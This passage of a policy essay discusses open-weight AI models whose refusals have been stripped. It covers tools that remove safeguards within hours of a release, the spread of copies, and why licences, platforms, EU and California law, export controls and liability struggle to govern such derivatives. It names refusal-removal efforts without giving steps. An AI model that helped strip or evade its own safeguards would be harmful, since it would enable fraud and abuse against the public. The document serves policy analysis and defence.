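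The evidence on stripped language models is mostly anecdotal. WXXI News describes a cybercrime forum member who wanted help with scam calls and was recommended a tool that removes refusals. Nobody knows whether the calls took place. A scam message usually contains nothing that identifies the model behind it, so the lack of documented cases isn't very reassuring.

Models with fewer refusals also have good uses. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its own systems. Security researchers need models that will discuss attacks, and a counterterrorism researcher told WXXI News that police could use modified models to simulate possible terrorist plots. A developer that counted every derivative with its refusals removed as misuse would count some of this work too.

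### What a developer can do with the knowledge

A developer can ask a hosting site to remove a harmful derivative, but copies make this difficult. One prolific producer's 192 stripped models had about 1,800 compressed copies on other people's accounts, or more than nine each. If each removal request succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of removing an original and nine copies is

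0.9^10 ≈ 35%.

Copies on private computers would remain even then.

Garcia and colleagues suggest that targeting the accounts that repackage models would be more effective, because three of them made 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but further copies of its models remain elsewhere. Another has repackaged more than 26,000 models, most of them ordinary, so removing the account would hurt many people who had done nothing wrong.

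Warnings can help where the operator is careless. A developer that learns of exposed servers can tell the cloud companies that host them, or publish instructions for checking and closing them. It can't reach every operator this way. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the servers it found, and many others were on home connections, where only the owner can fix the problem. A developer can also tell banks or child-protection groups what kind of misuse to expect from a derivative without knowing who runs it.

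This knowledge is probably most valuable when the developer plans its next model. The maker of the automated tool said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. A developer that sees this happen should assume that someone will remove the refusals from its next popular model within hours. That is another reason to test a version without refusals before release. If people are using modified copies of an image model to make abuse images, the developer can leave more material out of the next model's training data or keep its weights private.

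The developer can also look at why people want stripped models. General chatbots made up 37% of the programs Garcia and colleagues found, and some users complain that ordinary models refuse harmless requests. These users might have less reason to download a stripped model if the developer released a new one that refused fewer harmless requests. Such a release would not deter people who want help with a crime, and they can keep using the old model anyway.

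## What can licences, contracts and laws add?

A developer that finds a harmful derivative can't switch it off, but may have legal grounds to act against whoever made or hosts it. Most open-weight models come with a licence that sets out what people may do with the weights, and governments have added duties for developers, operators and hosting sites. Licences and laws work through the threat of a loss, so they have the most effect on companies that a court can find and that have money to lose.

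### How a licence tries to govern outputs nobody sees

Many licences include an acceptable use policy, which Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes as a developer's rules on how people can and cannot use its model. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* bans malware, fraud, weapons development and military uses, among many other things. It also bans presenting the model's output as human work and letting other people use the model for a banned purpose.

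Meta can't see what a downloaded model produces, so it has to place duties on the people who hold the weights. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), a user accepts the terms by clicking a button or by using the model. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must include a copy of the agreement, so that later recipients also get the terms. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model, but Meta has no way to check that they have. Meta also depends on outsiders to notice violations, and provides an email address for reporting them.

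The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with a licence from the OpenRAIL family, which bans certain uses and requires users to pass the bans on. The developers also reserved the right in that licence to restrict misuse remotely, although nothing in the weights would have let them do it.

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which come from ordinary software, allow almost any use as long as people keep the legal notices. Meta has moved towards permissive licences, and Willison (2026) welcomed its release of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under Apache 2.0. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that Google has done the same, while some leading Chinese developers have adopted stricter terms. For example, companies that sell access to Kimi K3 need a commercial agreement with its developer.

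Z.ai used the MIT licence for GLM-5.2 but wrote its own for GLM-5.3. According to noze, the new licence follows MIT almost word for word but adds one condition. The condition applies to companies that sell access to models as a service and that, together with their affiliates, take in more than $10 billion over any 12 months. They must pass a Z.ai security review before they use GLM-5.3 or a derivative commercially, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. Companies are exempt if they build the model into particular features of their own products or only relay requests to another host.

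| | MIT or Apache 2.0 | Llama 3.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | None | A long list | None |
| Duty when passing the model on | Keep the legal notices | Include the agreement and credit Llama | Much as under MIT |
| Who needs the developer's approval | Nobody | Companies with over 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model | Hosting companies with over $10 billion in revenue |

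The review could help, because a few very large cloud companies serve many customers. Z.ai could, for instance, require those companies to run filters or look for misuse. But a criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on a rented machine doesn't break its licence, which bans no uses. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has an unmodified MIT licence, and it accounted for 82% of the two models' combined downloads by 2 September. Brand and Lambert add that GLM-5.3's licence doesn't define "affiliates", which could discourage legitimate companies from adopting the model.

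### Little sign of enforcement

Developers have rarely enforced these terms. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) found that developers had suspended some accounts but that none had sought damages or a court order.

Copyright licences also have a weak legal basis. They have force because copying without permission would break the law. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright mostly doesn't cover model weights, which may be purely functional, or model outputs. If they are right, people may not need the developer's permission to copy weights or outputs.

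The developer could still argue that the user broke a contract, but someone who gets the model file from a friend or an unofficial source may never have agreed to one. In the US, federal copyright law can also override contract claims that would give a company copyright-like control over material that copyright doesn't protect. Courts haven't settled how this applies to model licences.

At least one developer has acted against modified copies. Meta sent a legal notice to Heretic, a project whose software removes refusals. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that the project then took down the Llama derivatives in every repository it controlled. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* notes that Meta's exact legal claims aren't fully public. The notice worked without a court ruling, probably because a small project had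 little to gain from fighting Meta. It didn't affect copies on other people's accounts. Meta would find this harder with Muse Glimmer, since its Apache 2.0 licence allows people to publish modified versions.

Meta may have acted in other cases, but outsiders can't tell. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* found that Meta did not disclose how, or how often, it enforces its use policy.

A simple calculation shows why even valid terms would do little against a hostile operator. The expected cost of breaking a licence is roughly

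chance that the developer notices × chance that it identifies the user × chance that it wins × damages.

Suppose the damages would be $1 million and the developer would win half its lawsuits. If a cloud company openly breaks the terms, the developer might notice nine times in ten and would certainly know whom to sue, so the company's expected cost is $450,000. If a criminal group runs the model privately, the developer might notice one time in 100 and identify the group in a tenth of those cases. That makes the expected cost $500, and the group probably wouldn't pay.

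Meta banned military uses of Llama 2, but Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from a military academy, had fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites this report as evidence that such bans are hard to enforce.

Henderson and Lemley would prefer that lawmakers restrict harmful uses directly rather than make every licence term binding, because broad terms can discourage good-faith research and let companies block competitors. An ordinary fraud law, for instance, applies to a scammer whether or not the scammer accepted Meta's terms, although it doesn't make the scammer easier to find.

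### What hosting platforms can do

A hosting site has more practical power than the developer over the copies it hosts. It can restrict downloads and remove models that break its rules. Buytaert adds that the site decides which security checks to run on uploaded files and what to tell visitors about a model's origin. A clear label saying that a modified model no longer refuses harmful requests would help a careless operator about to put it in a children's app.

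These measures work only on the site that applies them. The Llama 3.2 licence allows anyone who has the weights to redistribute them, so an approved user can lawfully publish a copy on a page without a gate, as long as they include the agreement. A hostile user can ignore that condition and publish the weights without it.

When one site removes a model, people can still share it on other sites or privately. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models designed to depict real people, after pressure from payment companies. Within about two months, users had moved thousands of them to Hugging Face. The ban still made the models harder to find for anyone who knew only Civitai, and Hugging Face could remove its copies too.

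### The EU's duties for developers

The EU's AI Act covers foreign developers that offer a model in the EU, even free of charge. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties took effect.

Developers of openly licensed models don't have to supply some of the technical documentation that the EU AI Act otherwise requires. They lose this exemption if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10^25 calculations. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25, so a new model trained with a similar amount of computation would be well over the threshold.

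The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking it as a hostile user might. It must also reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can do most of this before the weights are public. Afterwards, it can report only incidents that other people tell it about.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers meet these duties. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release. For open-weight models, it therefore puts more weight on safeguards before publication, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model.

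The duties mostly don't pass to people who modify a model. Under Commission guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with 10^25 calculations, that is about 3.3 × 10^24. Anthropic's researchers needed 2,200 GPU-hours to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. If each chip did 400 trillion useful calculations a second, the total was

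2,200 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3.2 × 10^21,

or about a thousandth of the threshold. The rule spares a hospital that adapts a model to its records from a great deal of paperwork, but it also spares someone who strips the refusals and publishes the result. Other laws may still apply to that person.

A developer can also try to avoid the EU. Stanford CRFM notes that Meta's terms for Llama 4 exclude EU users from its multimodal models, which handle pictures as well as text. If a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for sale there, the Commission's guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider. That company then takes on the provider's duties, even though it didn't train the model and may know little about its training data.

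### Marking rules in Europe and California

The AI Act also requires providers of systems that generate text, pictures, sound or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. Open-source systems are not exempt. The Act set a start date of 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers later agreed to give systems already on the market a few more months.

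The duty to mark output falls on whoever provides the finished system, so a company that builds a chatbot on a downloaded model has to make sure the chatbot's output carries a mark. The first draft of a separate code of practice, from December 2025, asked developers of open-weight models to build a mark into the weights. That would help cooperative companies comply, though fine-tuning can badly weaken such marks.

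The California AI Transparency Act (SB 942, amended by AB 853) has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio their systems produce, and offer a free tool for detecting them. The Act doesn't require disclosures in text.

California also uses licences to extend the duty to other operators. A covered company that licenses its system must contractually require the licensee to preserve the system's ability to add the disclosures. If the company learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. Violations can cost $5,000 a day. Henderson and Lemley cite the Act as an example of lawmakers relying on licence terms whose force is doubtful, but the state can also penalise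 the company directly.

A revocable licence suits a developer that supplies an image model to 20 known businesses. It works poorly for a public download, because the developer doesn't know who has the model and copies still run after the licence is revoked. Apache 2.0 describes its copyright permission as irrevocable, so it isn't a safe choice for a developer that must be able to revoke permission.

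From 1 January 2027, the Act also applies to sites that offer the weights or source code of generative AI systems to Californians. Such a site must not knowingly make available a system that doesn't add the disclosures. From the same date, large social networks, search engines and similar services must check content for provenance data (records of where it came from) and show users what they find.

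The rule for hosting sites is probably the law's most useful provision for open-weight image models, because a few sites handle a large share of public downloads. Much will depend on the word "knowingly", because a site can't test every derivative by hand, and one that never checks may be able to say it didn't know. People can also publish the same file outside California's jurisdiction.

### What export controls can reach

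Export controls normally restrict what a company may send abroad, but US law can also treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work for AI, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once its weights are public.

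Hosted access is one chokepoint, as the June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. Anthropic turned the models off for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that the order came in an unpublished letter. Downloadable models can't be turned off this way, which the article lists as one of their advantages for companies outside the US.

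In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control weights directly, with a rule that required licences to export the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the rule excluded open-weight models. Officials judged at the time that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks.

The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, on the assumption that nobody would bother to divert them. Each stronger open-weight release would therefore have exempted more closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration moved to withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Chris McGuire, a former US official, confirmed in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the government still wasn't enforcing those controls in June 2026, even as it imposed new ones on Anthropic.

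A government could require a licence before a domestic developer publishes weights. In the US, such a rule would face a free-speech challenge because courts have treated computer code as speech. According to an article in Just Security, developers would also have to check who their users were, which would end open access, and the controls would do little about misuse inside the country.

China could also use export controls. Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* describes a Chinese proposal for new controls as a sign that Beijing could stop the flow of open models if it wanted to. Such a rule would do much more than an American one to stop future releases by Z.ai or Moonshot because it would apply before publication, but neither country can recall GLM-5.3, which is already public.

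Lawfare reports that there is talk in the US of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Such measures could lead the large American cloud providers to stop hosting a model. The measures would hardly affect someone who already had a copy at home, except by leaving that person with fewer hosted alternatives that have filters and logs.

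Export law can cover outputs as well as weights. Another article in Just Security explains that the US definition of controlled technology depends on what the information is, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it. A missile design from a chatbot could therefore count as controlled technology. A hosted service can try to block such answers for foreign users. If the model runs on a private computer, the government would have to learn that the answer existed before it could enforce the law.

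### Who should answer for a modified model?

Buytaert would place responsibility on whoever controls each decision. The developer would answer for testing and release, the hosting site for showing where a file came from, the product builder for what the system may do, and the user for deliberate misuse. He compares this with road safety, where manufacturers must meet safety standards and drivers need licences. In many American states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be held partly liable for a later crash.

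This division makes sense for a lot of ordinary harm. A company whose AI agent deletes records without asking anyone could have prevented the damage by changing the agent's permissions. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face makes a similar point in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, saying that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model.

The opposing view puts more of the burden on the developer, because nobody can undo its decision to release a model. An article in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models a terrible idea but argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, whether their models are open or closed. Özcan and colleagues would allow open release only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable. They observe that one company can now freely publish a model that another would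 consider too dangerous to release.

Buytaert's principle supports part of this view. The developer controls the release, so the developer should be held responsible for publishing a model without first testing it with its safeguards removed.

It's harder to say whether a developer that tested carefully should still pay for what strangers do later. Suppose publishing a model would bring users $500 million in benefits, cause $50 million in harm and earn the developer $20 million. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $30 million by publishing, so it would keep the model private, even though the public would have gained far more than it lost. With no liability, the developer would also publish a model that brought $50 million in benefits and caused $500 million in harm.

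A duty of care would handle both cases better. A developer would be liable if it skipped reasonable tests of a version with its safeguards removed, or published the model despite results that showed serious danger, but not for every later crime. Courts would need an agreed standard for those tests, and Özcan and colleagues found no common one in 2025. People who remove the safeguards or misuse the model would remain responsible for their own acts, though many would be hard to find or unable to pay.

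National borders also limit this approach. Hall reports that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, were Chinese open-weight models in August 2026. In the same article, Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere. An American liability rule could make Meta more careful, but it would affect Z.ai mainly through its business with American companies, and it wouldn't affect someone who downloads a Chinese model at home.
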